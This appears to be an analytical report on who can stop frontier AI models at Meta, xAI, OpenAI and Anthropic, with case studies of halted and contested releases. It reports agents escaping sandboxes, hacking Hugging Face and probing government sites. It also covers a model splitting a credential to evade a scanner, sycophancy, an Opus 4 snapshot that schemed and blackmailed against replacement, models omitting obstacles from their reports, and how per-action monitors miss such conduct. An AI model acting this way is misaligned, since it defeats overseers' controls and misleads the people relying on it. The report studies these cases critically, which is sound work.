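Oversight above these officials is weaker. An internal governance team periodically reviews Meta's risk management, and the board of directors oversees "product and regulatory compliance". The framework does not expressly let either body reverse an approval, and it does not require the Chief AI Officer to send the board any test results before a release.

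Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, chairs its board and controls a majority of the shareholder votes. Most directors have no job at Meta, so they are independent of management in the usual corporate sense, but Zuckerberg can decide whether they keep their seats. Meta has no counterpart to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or the OpenAI Foundation, which choose directors without needing ordinary shareholders' votes. So nobody who oversees the Chief AI Officer is independent of Zuckerberg, who could presumably also give the Chief AI Officer instructions.

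### xAI: a condition without a decision-maker

In its framework of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) promises to develop, release or use a model only if the "systemic risks" it poses "are determined to be acceptable". This covers training and internal use as well as release, so on paper it is broader than Google's review. It is also broader than xAI's previous framework, in which METR had found conditions for halting deployment but not development.

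xAI names no executive, committee or board to make the determination that this promise requires. It mentions "risk owners", who are responsible for reducing particular risks and watching for critical incidents, but does not identify them or give them a right to stop work. xAI says it may temporarily shut down a system if leaving it running would "materially and unjustifiably" make harm more likely, but does not specify who would give the order. The governance section is two sentences long and refers to unspecified internal structures and to legal and compliance reviews.

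In 2025, METR compared twelve frameworks and found accountability provisions in all of them, including xAI's. But readers can infer little from this alone about who at xAI could stop a model.

It is also unclear when anyone would have to apply the promise to training. xAI makes its evaluations a precondition for public release and conducts a full risk assessment at least once a year. It may also run smaller evaluations, for example after a serious incident or when it releases an updated model. None of these sets a fixed point at which a training team must ask permission to continue.

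xAI does test for some of the relevant behaviour. It measures models' propensity to deceive users, and it trains against deception. Its evaluators might therefore discover something like the nine falsified logs. The framework just leaves open where their report would go next.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved xAI from fourth place to seventh and gave it a failing grade, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The index covers six areas of safety, so the rankings do not depend only on who can stop a model. WIRED reported on a letter urging SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns xAI, to tell investors whether xAI would continue developing frontier models. If it would, the letter called for xAI to be required to publish a safety and governance plan. SpaceX and xAI did not immediately respond. xAI's public June framework has two sentences on governance,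 which would hardly satisfy the letter's request.

Elon Musk controls SpaceX, and xAI's framework describes no overseer. If Musk wanted to release the model despite the nine logs, no official named in the framework would have the right to refuse. One could argue that xAI doesn't need to name a decision-maker, because everyone there knows that Musk can settle any question. The short chain of command might also get the logs to him faster than four layers of management would get them to a decision-maker at Google.

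## Cases in which a developer held back a model or suspended work

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. This is the clearest publicly known case of a developer withholding a model because of its behavior rather than its capabilities. Most of the other known halts were also at OpenAI. They affected releases, internal use or training.

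### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model, on 3 September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal report that broke the news about the model's successor. Version 6.1 was supposed to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help, but in internal tests it went beyond the scope of its tasks and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

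*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, identified two evaluations in which the model did worse than its predecessor. One tested whether the model stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it reported the actions it had taken. The nine falsified logs would count against a model in the second kind of test. Jain said in a statement quoted in AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh that gain against unauthorised behaviour.

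The gain and the problem may both have come from the model's greater persistence. A less persistent model tends to stop and ask for help when it meets an obstacle, while a more persistent one looks for a way around it. That is useful if the obstacle is a software bug but dangerous if it is a security rule.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the bar that Jain mentioned. Her comparison with the predecessor suggests a rule that a new model should not behave worse than the one it replaces. Such a rule would give evaluators a number to compare results with, which they usually lack for evidence of misalignment.

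However, the comparison requires many runs. Suppose the previous model falsified three logs in 500 runs and the new one falsifies nine in 500. If both models were equally prone to do this, each of the twelve cases would be equally likely to come from either, and the new model would account for at least nine of them by chance about 7% of the time (299/4,096). With ten times as many runs and the same rates, such a gap would almost never occur by chance.

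A comparative bar also depends on how safe the predecessor was. If the first model was dangerous, each successor could pass and still be dangerous. And a more capable model may do more harm than its predecessor even if it misbehaves only as often.

OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed who made the decision. Altman or someone he designated could have made it, with or without a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could have ordered the halt. AP attributed the halt to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers, so those concerns evidently reached someone who could stop a major launch. Jain may have made the decision or only announced it. Nobody may have formally rejected the model, since a release normally waits for approval and the safety staff may never have asked for it.

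OpenAI spread the Preparedness team's work across other groups in the summer, and Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reported that the previous head of systems safety, Johannes Heidecke, had also left. About two months after the reorganisation, OpenAI held back a flagship model because of poor results on alignment tests. This is some evidence against the fear that its safety staff lost influence that summer.

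But OpenAI also had unusually little to lose by delaying. Customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, and OpenAI was under heavy public pressure after a series of incidents. When a developer loses little by delaying, even a low probability of dangerous misalignment can justify a halt, as in the earlier worked example. OpenAI might have chosen differently if it had had no other new model to sell and a rival had been far ahead.

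The announcement covered only the release, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's staff could keep using GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when GPT-6 Astra came out, describes an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of Astra and similar models. If GPT-6.1 Astra passed that evaluation before it failed the release tests, staff may have kept using it with the faults Jain described.

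News reports differed on how final the decision was. AP called it a delay, Gangwar called it a cancellation, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model. The decision turned out to be closer to a cancellation. By early November, OpenAI's *Safety* news page linked to GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, two other models in the series, but not to a GPT-6.1 Astra.

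OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later that month. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions.

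The successor therefore seems to have improved more at staying within its authority than at reporting honestly on its work. A strict rule against any decline would have held back the successor too. OpenAI apparently accepted some decline in honest reporting because it had a partial remedy and the other results were good.

### The August slowdown of Astra

OpenAI had slowed work with GPT-6 Astra itself in August for a different reason. After several days of tests, the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyber capability. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, limits on the model's access to networks and tools, and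 better protection against its theft.

The evidence concerned Astra's capabilities, and OpenAI had already published a threshold for it. The company acted on the possibility that Astra was over the threshold, before confirming it. The halt was partial, since work that met the new requirements could continue.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing the release of one of its models over cyber risk. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release.

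Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was proud the company was "erring on the side of caution". Constantin (2026) was less impressed in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times in the previous three weeks. OpenAI had deliberately lowered some safeguards for those tests, but the escapes still gave the company reason to doubt it could contain a more capable model.

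Altman gave a broader explanation, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if it felt that capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Capabilities can outpace alignment research even if a particular model behaves fairly well, and OpenAI's published tests suggest that Astra behaved better than its predecessor. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), however, took Altman's statement as a sign that Astra was showing misalignment.

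In one of these tests, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of runs. On 1 September, OpenAI reported that Astra never did, and called Astra its most aligned model to date. OpenAI had modelled the test on a recent incident, so the result is good evidence that it had fixed that fault, but weaker evidence about faults nobody had yet seen.

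The slowdown ended 27 days after OpenAI announced it, when the company released Astra on 3 September. In one of the tests that had confirmed its Critical rating, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack. OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release the model.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful cyber requests in tests designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber skills. The wider release was also phased, beginning with businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

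OpenAI ended the August halt by adding safeguards around the model, without making it less capable. But it replaced GPT-6.1 Astra, whose problem was its behavior. Safeguards can also contain misbehavior, but they are less reassuring when the model may work against them. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

The SSC probably cleared the release. The Chinese technology outlet CNMO科技 reported in *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026) that the committee has the final say over OpenAI's new models, including Astra. If so, OpenAI needs the committee's approval before a release, a requirement the published legal terms do not make clear. The article did not describe a vote or any conditions. Kolter, the committee's chair, had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents by then. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed who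 ordered the slowdown.

Paul Christiano joined the committee six days after Astra's release and less than three weeks before OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. He joined too late to vote on the first model as a member. He may have influenced the decision to hold back the second, but nothing published shows that he did.

### Limiting a release as a precaution

A developer can also restrict who receives a model. According to MacRumors (2026), Anthropic gave Claude Mythos only to selected companies, including Apple, and the stated reason was the model's capability to both find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic's policy assigns such decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

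The restriction makes sense as a protection against misuse, because Apple is much less likely than an unknown customer to use the model for a crime. It would do little about misalignment, since a model inclined to deceive its users could also deceive Apple's engineers or Anthropic's own. The review before internal deployment matters more for that danger. Anthropic described such a review in its August 2026 Risk Report, but there appears to be no public case of the review leading Anthropic to withhold a model from its staff.

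In 2025 OpenAI delayed a model without reporting any adverse finding. It had planned to publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone could download and run it. Altman announced the delay himself, saying OpenAI needed more time for safety tests and could not take the weights back after publishing them, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. OpenAI published the weights that August.

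Waiting was more valuable in this case because the release was irreversible. If evaluators discover a week after launch that a hosted model falsifies logs, the company can withdraw the model or add a monitor. Once the company has published the weights, it can only warn people. A company might therefore reasonably accept a 1% chance of dangerous misalignment in a hosted model but not in a downloadable one.

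### Suspending internal use

In 2026, OpenAI suspended a limited internal trial of a model because of unwanted behaviour that the company's existing evaluations had missed, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The model was trained to work by itself for very long periods and had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a mathematical problem open since 1946.

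In one case, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's instructions asked entrants to submit on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted its entry.

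In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the same problem. A security scanner detected an access credential and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the credential by splitting it into two pieces, which it rejoined when needed. It told the user it was doing this to get past the scanner.

The second case is less worrying than the nine falsified logs in that the model did not hide what it was doing. But it shows why a monitor that checks one action at a time may fail, because each step could look harmless even though the steps together defeated a security control.

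OpenAI paused internal access to the model and used the failures to write new tests. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the model to remember them better. A new monitor follows all of the work and can pause it until a user has checked what happened.

OpenAI tested the changes by replaying a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model was trying to clear some stuck processes and issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it could do so.

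The rating of that incident affected when the halt could end. The timeout prevented damage, and the model had shown no restraint. The incident could be called minor because no damage occurred and the model had an ordinary technical purpose, but an evaluator who rated actions by the harm they could have caused might have kept the halt in place for longer.

OpenAI eventually restored limited access. On 20 July it reported that the model had been back in use for several weeks without seriously circumventing the safeguards. The company did not disclose who ordered or ended the pause, or how long it lasted. OpenAI quickly withdrew the contest entry, but several competitors had already seen it and used its method.

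In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after Claude took unintended actions on real websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that some of these websites were run by US government agencies, and that in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic suspended access even though it called the impact minimal.

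Anthropic responded to this evidence of misalignment by suspending live internet access in its tests, which removed the opportunity for harm while it investigated. It could do this quickly and without withdrawing any model. However, tests are less realistic without the live internet. A model may recognise them as tests more easily, and evaluators may miss misconduct that would appear only on real websites. Anthropic does not appear to have named the person who ordered the suspension. The Responsible Scaling Officer may not have needed to approve it, because a change to test conditions might not count as a development or deployment decision.

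### Pausing training

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled environment during a cybersecurity test and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model were involved. The incident was evidence of capability, because the attack required considerable skill, and of misalignment, because the agents attacked a company outside their task.

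OpenAI responded by immediately stopping its most capable models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, described this as a pause in only some aspects of training. OpenAI continued smaller-scale work afterwards under stricter controls.

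Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model, which presumably ruled out releasing it or using it internally. This may be the most complete halt in the public record, but OpenAI has disclosed very little about it and has not named the model.

Before resuming, OpenAI isolated risky work more strictly, added barriers between that work and the internet, and extended its monitoring. The monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. OpenAI also strengthened its alignment training and raised the standards a model must meet.

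OpenAI made alignment a more explicit condition for its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it kept on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller experiments. On 1 September it announced that it had restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It is unclear whether the run had begun before the pause, because OpenAI first described it as "planned" and later said it had been "restarted". OpenAI did not publish the evidence of alignment that had persuaded it to go ahead, or name the people who judged that evidence.

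The second pause followed OpenAI's disclosure on Friday 25 September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching US government websites during the summer. Within hours, OpenAI had paused training of its latest models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

In one incident, agents found keys to data held by the Department of Education, but collected only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere online without instructions to do so. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

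These incidents caused much less harm than the attack on Hugging Face, which Altman still considered the most severe. OpenAI may have reacted strongly because the incidents came after the safety problems of July, and repeated misconduct is harder to blame on one faulty test. Publicity may also have contributed, since the conduct dated from the summer but the pause came within hours of the disclosure. It is unclear when OpenAI's leaders first learned of the incidents, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company paused mainly because of the evidence or because of the reaction it expected.

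OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It gave no end date and expected to have to pause again. It released further models in October and November, so training has probably resumed, although some of those models may have been finished before the pause. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra three days after announcing the pause, but did not say whether the two decisions were connected.

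### Has any developer stopped a training run over misalignment?

| Case | Evidence | What stopped | Who decided | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model, by July 2026 | Misalignment | Internal use | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | New training, tests and monitoring |
| OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | Both | Some training and internal work | Not disclosed | Two weeks, or longer for the largest run | Stricter isolation, monitoring and alignment standards |
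| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Capability | Release and some internal work | Slowdown not disclosed; SSC reportedly had the final say on release | 27 days until release | Stronger safeguards and limited access |
| OpenAI's latest models, September 2026 | Misalignment | Training | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Misalignment | Release | Not disclosed | Apparently permanent | GPT-6.2 Astra took its place |
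| Anthropic's internal evaluations, October 2026 | Misalignment | Live internet access | Apparently not disclosed | Not known | Not known |

In a broad sense, OpenAI has stopped training over misalignment twice. In July and again in September 2026, it suspended training on its latest models after agents did things nobody had asked them to do. The hold on its largest run is the strongest example, because OpenAI explicitly required more evidence of alignment before going ahead.

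No developer appears to have announced that it stopped a training run because it found that the model was becoming misaligned. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of Astra's training even though Astra had not been involved. That was a reasonable precaution, because models trained in similar ways may share the same faults. But a company can pause a group of models after a public embarrassment without being able to reliably tell when a particular run is going wrong.

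Google does not appear to have announced a comparable halt. OpenAI and other companies with similar incidents have drawn different conclusions about whether to stop. Meta disclosed in August 2026 that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to MacRumors, and Anthropic found that Claude had done something similar. Later that month Anthropic said its safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down, Axios reported.

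The public record probably leaves out many halts. OpenAI notified federal agencies about its agents because the agents had used those agencies' websites, and the Hugging Face attack affected another company. GPT-6.1 Astra had a planned launch date, and the Wall Street Journal reported the decision first. A halted training run may involve none of these circumstances. If a manager stops a run because the model has started to falsify logs, no customer is waiting for the model and no outsider has been harmed. OpenAI publicly described even the two-week pause in the summer only after it had ended.

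An absence of reports is therefore weak evidence that a company has never stopped a run. Suppose, for illustration, that Google had stopped three training runs over misalignment, and that each had a 10% chance of becoming public. Outsiders would hear about none of them 73% of the time (0.9³). If each had an 80% chance, outsiders would hear about none of them less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008), so the absence of reports would be much stronger evidence.

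The record may also make the companies that do disclose look better than they are. Delaying a model for safety reasons makes a developer look responsible, so companies have an incentive to publicise such delays and to describe delays with several causes as safety decisions. They have less reason to mention a run that their evaluators wanted to stop but their managers continued. Kolter's testimony that the SSC twice requested delays is a rare account of decisions that OpenAI had not announced, but he did not identify the models.

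Employees could fill some of these gaps, but doing so may put their jobs at risk. Two of the three dismissed safety employees who wrote to the SSC had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and one of the two, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact for it. Korbak and colleagues warned that staff no longer knew what conduct could get them fired. Anyone at OpenAI who knows of an undisclosed halt, or of a run that should have been stopped, now has to consider that risk before speaking about it.

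## Cases in which a safety warning did not stop a release

A warning can fail to stop a release because it is too vague, because the developer has since changed the model, or because the person giving it has no vote. Even a formal right of approval does not always prevent a release. Microsoft and OpenAI once shared a board that reviewed new models, and Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on the public without the board's clearance.

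### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. This was a form of misalignment, though much milder than sabotage.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to training. OpenAI uses several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like being agreed with, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

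The updated model did well on most automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions, seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced model designers spend time with each new model and judge how it behaves, a process it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy, and several were more concerned about its tone and style.

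OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold the update based on these impressions alone. It released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The company did not name the person who decided, and nothing in its account suggests that the testers had a vote.

The decision is easier to understand given how much evidence favored release. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, estimated that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before a release. It pointed out that odd models are common and can be very hard to diagnose, so relying on impressions feels risky.

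However, the favourable user test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, which its A/B tests also measure. A model that had learned to please users would do well on such a test whether or not it was good for them.

Suppose, for illustration, that an update has a 5% chance of a serious behavioural fault, and that the testers' unease is four times likelier if it has one. The odds become:

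(0.05 / 0.95) × 4 ≈ 0.21

That puts the probability that the update was faulty at about 17%. If a faulty update were only a fifth as likely as a sound one to please users, the good A/B result would bring the probability back down to about 4%. But if a sycophantic update pleases users just as often as a sound one, the result is not evidence either way, and the probability stays at 17%. OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so it would probably have lost little by holding one back for a week or two to investigate.

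The company's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. An evaluator who found the nine falsified logs might have understood what they meant and still had no recognised ground under the company's rules for stopping the release.

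By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Although the withdrawal was quick, even a few days' exposure can matter when a product has so many users. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If 200 million of them used the updated model and it pushed one in 100,000 into a rash decision, that would be 2,000 people.

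OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to treat hallucination (inventing facts), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block the launch. It also committed to blocking launches because of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some models before launch.

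The new rules made it harder to use good scores to answer a concern that no test had measured, but they did not give the testers a vote. Bad behaviour stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra the following year, but in that case the evaluators had poor test results to support their concerns. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether a tester's sense that something was off would now be enough to stop a launch.

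### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic received a much more definite warning that spring. It had hired Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, to examine an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 (a version saved before training was complete). Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) quotes Apollo as finding that the snapshot had tried to write self-propagating worms (programs that spread copies of themselves), fabricated legal documents, and left hidden notes for future instances of itself, all to undermine its developers' intentions. Fortune (2025) reported that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied.

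Apollo did not believe the snapshot was capable enough to cause catastrophic harm by scheming. But the snapshot schemed so often when deception would help it achieve something that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally". Anthropic published this conclusion in the system card, its report on the model's tests, and *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* reproduces the passage.

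This advice was unusual because it covered internal deployment, which many companies' policies treat lightly, and because it rested only on the model's tendencies. Apollo agreed that the snapshot was too weak to cause a catastrophe, so a company that judged only that risk could have accepted all of Apollo's findings and still proceeded.

Apollo was a contractor with no vote on the release. Anthropic did not dispute Apollo's findings and said they largely matched its own observations. It attributed them largely, but not entirely, to a fault it had not yet fixed in the snapshot Apollo tested. That snapshot was far too likely to obey harmful instructions in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, and most of Apollo's tests involved system prompts. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version in May 2025.

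Apollo had objected only to the snapshot, so Anthropic literally followed the advice about external release by choosing a different version. It would be more accurate to say that further training made the advice out of date, because Anthropic changed the model and then decided for itself that the change was good enough. It is less clear whether the company also kept the snapshot out of internal use.

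Anthropic did not bring Apollo back to test the final version, a choice that a critic in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called strange. The critic thought the system card was good overall and that companies that never admit such risks were far worse.

A second test could have checked Anthropic's diagnosis. If the deception came almost entirely from excessive obedience to system prompts, it would have nearly disappeared once Anthropic fixed that obedience. But if the snapshot also had a separate tendency to scheme, further training might have taught it to behave well only in situations resembling the tests. Anthropic's pilot sabotage report later that year included an appendix on how early alignment evaluations had influenced training.

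Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic published a detailed alignment assessment. In one scenario in the system card, the model learned from fictional emails that a new system would replace it, and on multiple occasions it tried to blackmail an engineer over an affair. Fortune contrasted this full report with the late or missing reports that had recently drawn criticism of Google and OpenAI. Outsiders could judge Anthropic's decision, but only after the model was on sale.

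Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed a capability threshold, but it applied stricter protections as a precaution. Apollo's finding did not automatically lead to a similar response, because Anthropic's policy then required it to address misalignment only in models that could do enough AI research by themselves.

### The board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared

The joint Deployment Safety Board had a more formal role than Apollo. According to Microsoft, the two companies established the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds for new models. A model that reached a threshold was supposed to be reviewed before its first release, or before either company deployed it in another product.

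In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India who did not know they were using it, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI reportedly advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance. The investigation, published in April 2026 by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents.

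Microsoft has said that the companies did use the review process for GPT-4. Both accounts could be true if the board reviewed the model after the Indian test began but before its wider release. Microsoft may also not have considered a limited trial to be a full deployment. OpenAI runs A/B tests on small groups because trials reveal problems that laboratory tests miss, but it says it runs its safety checks first. Even a small trial can harm the people in it.

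OpenAI had little power to enforce its objection because Microsoft, its main investor, controlled Bing and already had the model. A joint board works only if both partners are willing to wait for its decision, and OpenAI would have had to risk its most important business relationship to make Microsoft wait.

A later dispute, raised in May 2026 during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, needed the board's approval. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). An expert on nonprofits testified that a board could not accept such conduct, but he was assuming that Molo's facts were correct.

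*Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* quotes her wider concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". The directors who dismissed him in November 2023 had also complained about his candour.

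Murati's answer was about what Altman told her, and does not show that the model was released without a review. An executive who doubts such a claim can ask the lawyers directly, and may still be able to send the model to the board.

Altman denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying" and testified that he believed he was honest and trustworthy, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk planned to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). But the lawsuit was about OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, so the verdict does not settle whether GPT-4 Turbo needed approval.

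Someone could have honestly believed that the model did not need the board's review. The board's thresholds concerned capability, and a cheaper version of a model it had already reviewed might not have crossed a new threshold. But it is dangerous to let an executive who wants to launch a model report that it is exempt. If the board never sees the model, it cannot give advice that someone would have to take responsibility for rejecting. OpenAI's current framework partly addresses this by leaving unclear cases to the Safety Advisory Group.

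### Releases and staff warnings in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability", meaning a race to build AI systems that people cannot effectively monitor. Two days later the company released GPT-6 Astra, which it acknowledged was harder to monitor than its predecessor. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah) presents this as one of several cases in which OpenAI's actions contradicted its words.

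No public evidence suggests that Pachocki opposed the release, so executives probably did not overrule their chief scientist. OpenAI could also reply that monitoring is only one safeguard and that Astra was its most aligned model to date. That reply is weaker than it seems, because it is harder to confirm that a model is aligned when the model is hard to monitor.

Koch and his co-authors make the more serious charge that OpenAI failed to monitor the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, even after catching them breaking out of confinement to collude. If the charge is right, OpenAI had evidence of misalignment and let internal work continue without the closer supervision the evidence warranted.

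Another complaint concerned a risk assessment that OpenAI may never have carried out. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company committed to placing each new model in a risk tier for four kinds of danger, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, had found that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. The company had published results under its *Preparedness Framework*, but that framework has no category for loss of control.

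OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. It described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices meet regulatory requirements. It may have assigned the tiers privately, and it published some alignment tests of Astra. But if nobody assigned a tier for loss of control, the people approving the release never had to formally assess that danger, which the summer's incidents had made the most pressing.

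Some employees have given warnings too general to apply to a particular release. AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) covered the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Coxon may be right about the race, but he did not point to a test result or a model that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could rule on.

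In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. The report, which Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026) relayed, drew on more than two dozen sources. These warnings came before the models' release, and six days later Anthropic's pause on general releases became public, as Eadicicco reported. Whether the employees' doubts influenced that decision is unknown.

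### Ambiguity, timing and votes

| Case | Warning | Adviser's formal power | Reason for going ahead | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | OpenAI reportedly advised against the test | Partner in a joint review board | Unclear | Microsoft ran the test |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Murati disbelieved a claim that lawyers had exempted a model, apparently this one | Chief technology officer | Altman reportedly said the model could skip the board | The parties disputed the facts in court |
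| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Apollo advised against deploying an early snapshot | Contractor without a vote | Anthropic had found a main cause and trained the model further | Anthropic released a later version and published the advice |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Testers felt the model was slightly off | Apparently no vote | Users liked the update | OpenAI withdrew it and changed its launch rules |

A vote would have helped some of these advisers more than others. OpenAI's testers might have voted to approve the GPT-4o update, because they had not identified the fault. Apollo had a clear objection and would probably have used a vote to insist on testing the final version. The partners in the Deployment Safety Board already had a right of review, but the board did not control Bing, so it could not enforce that right.

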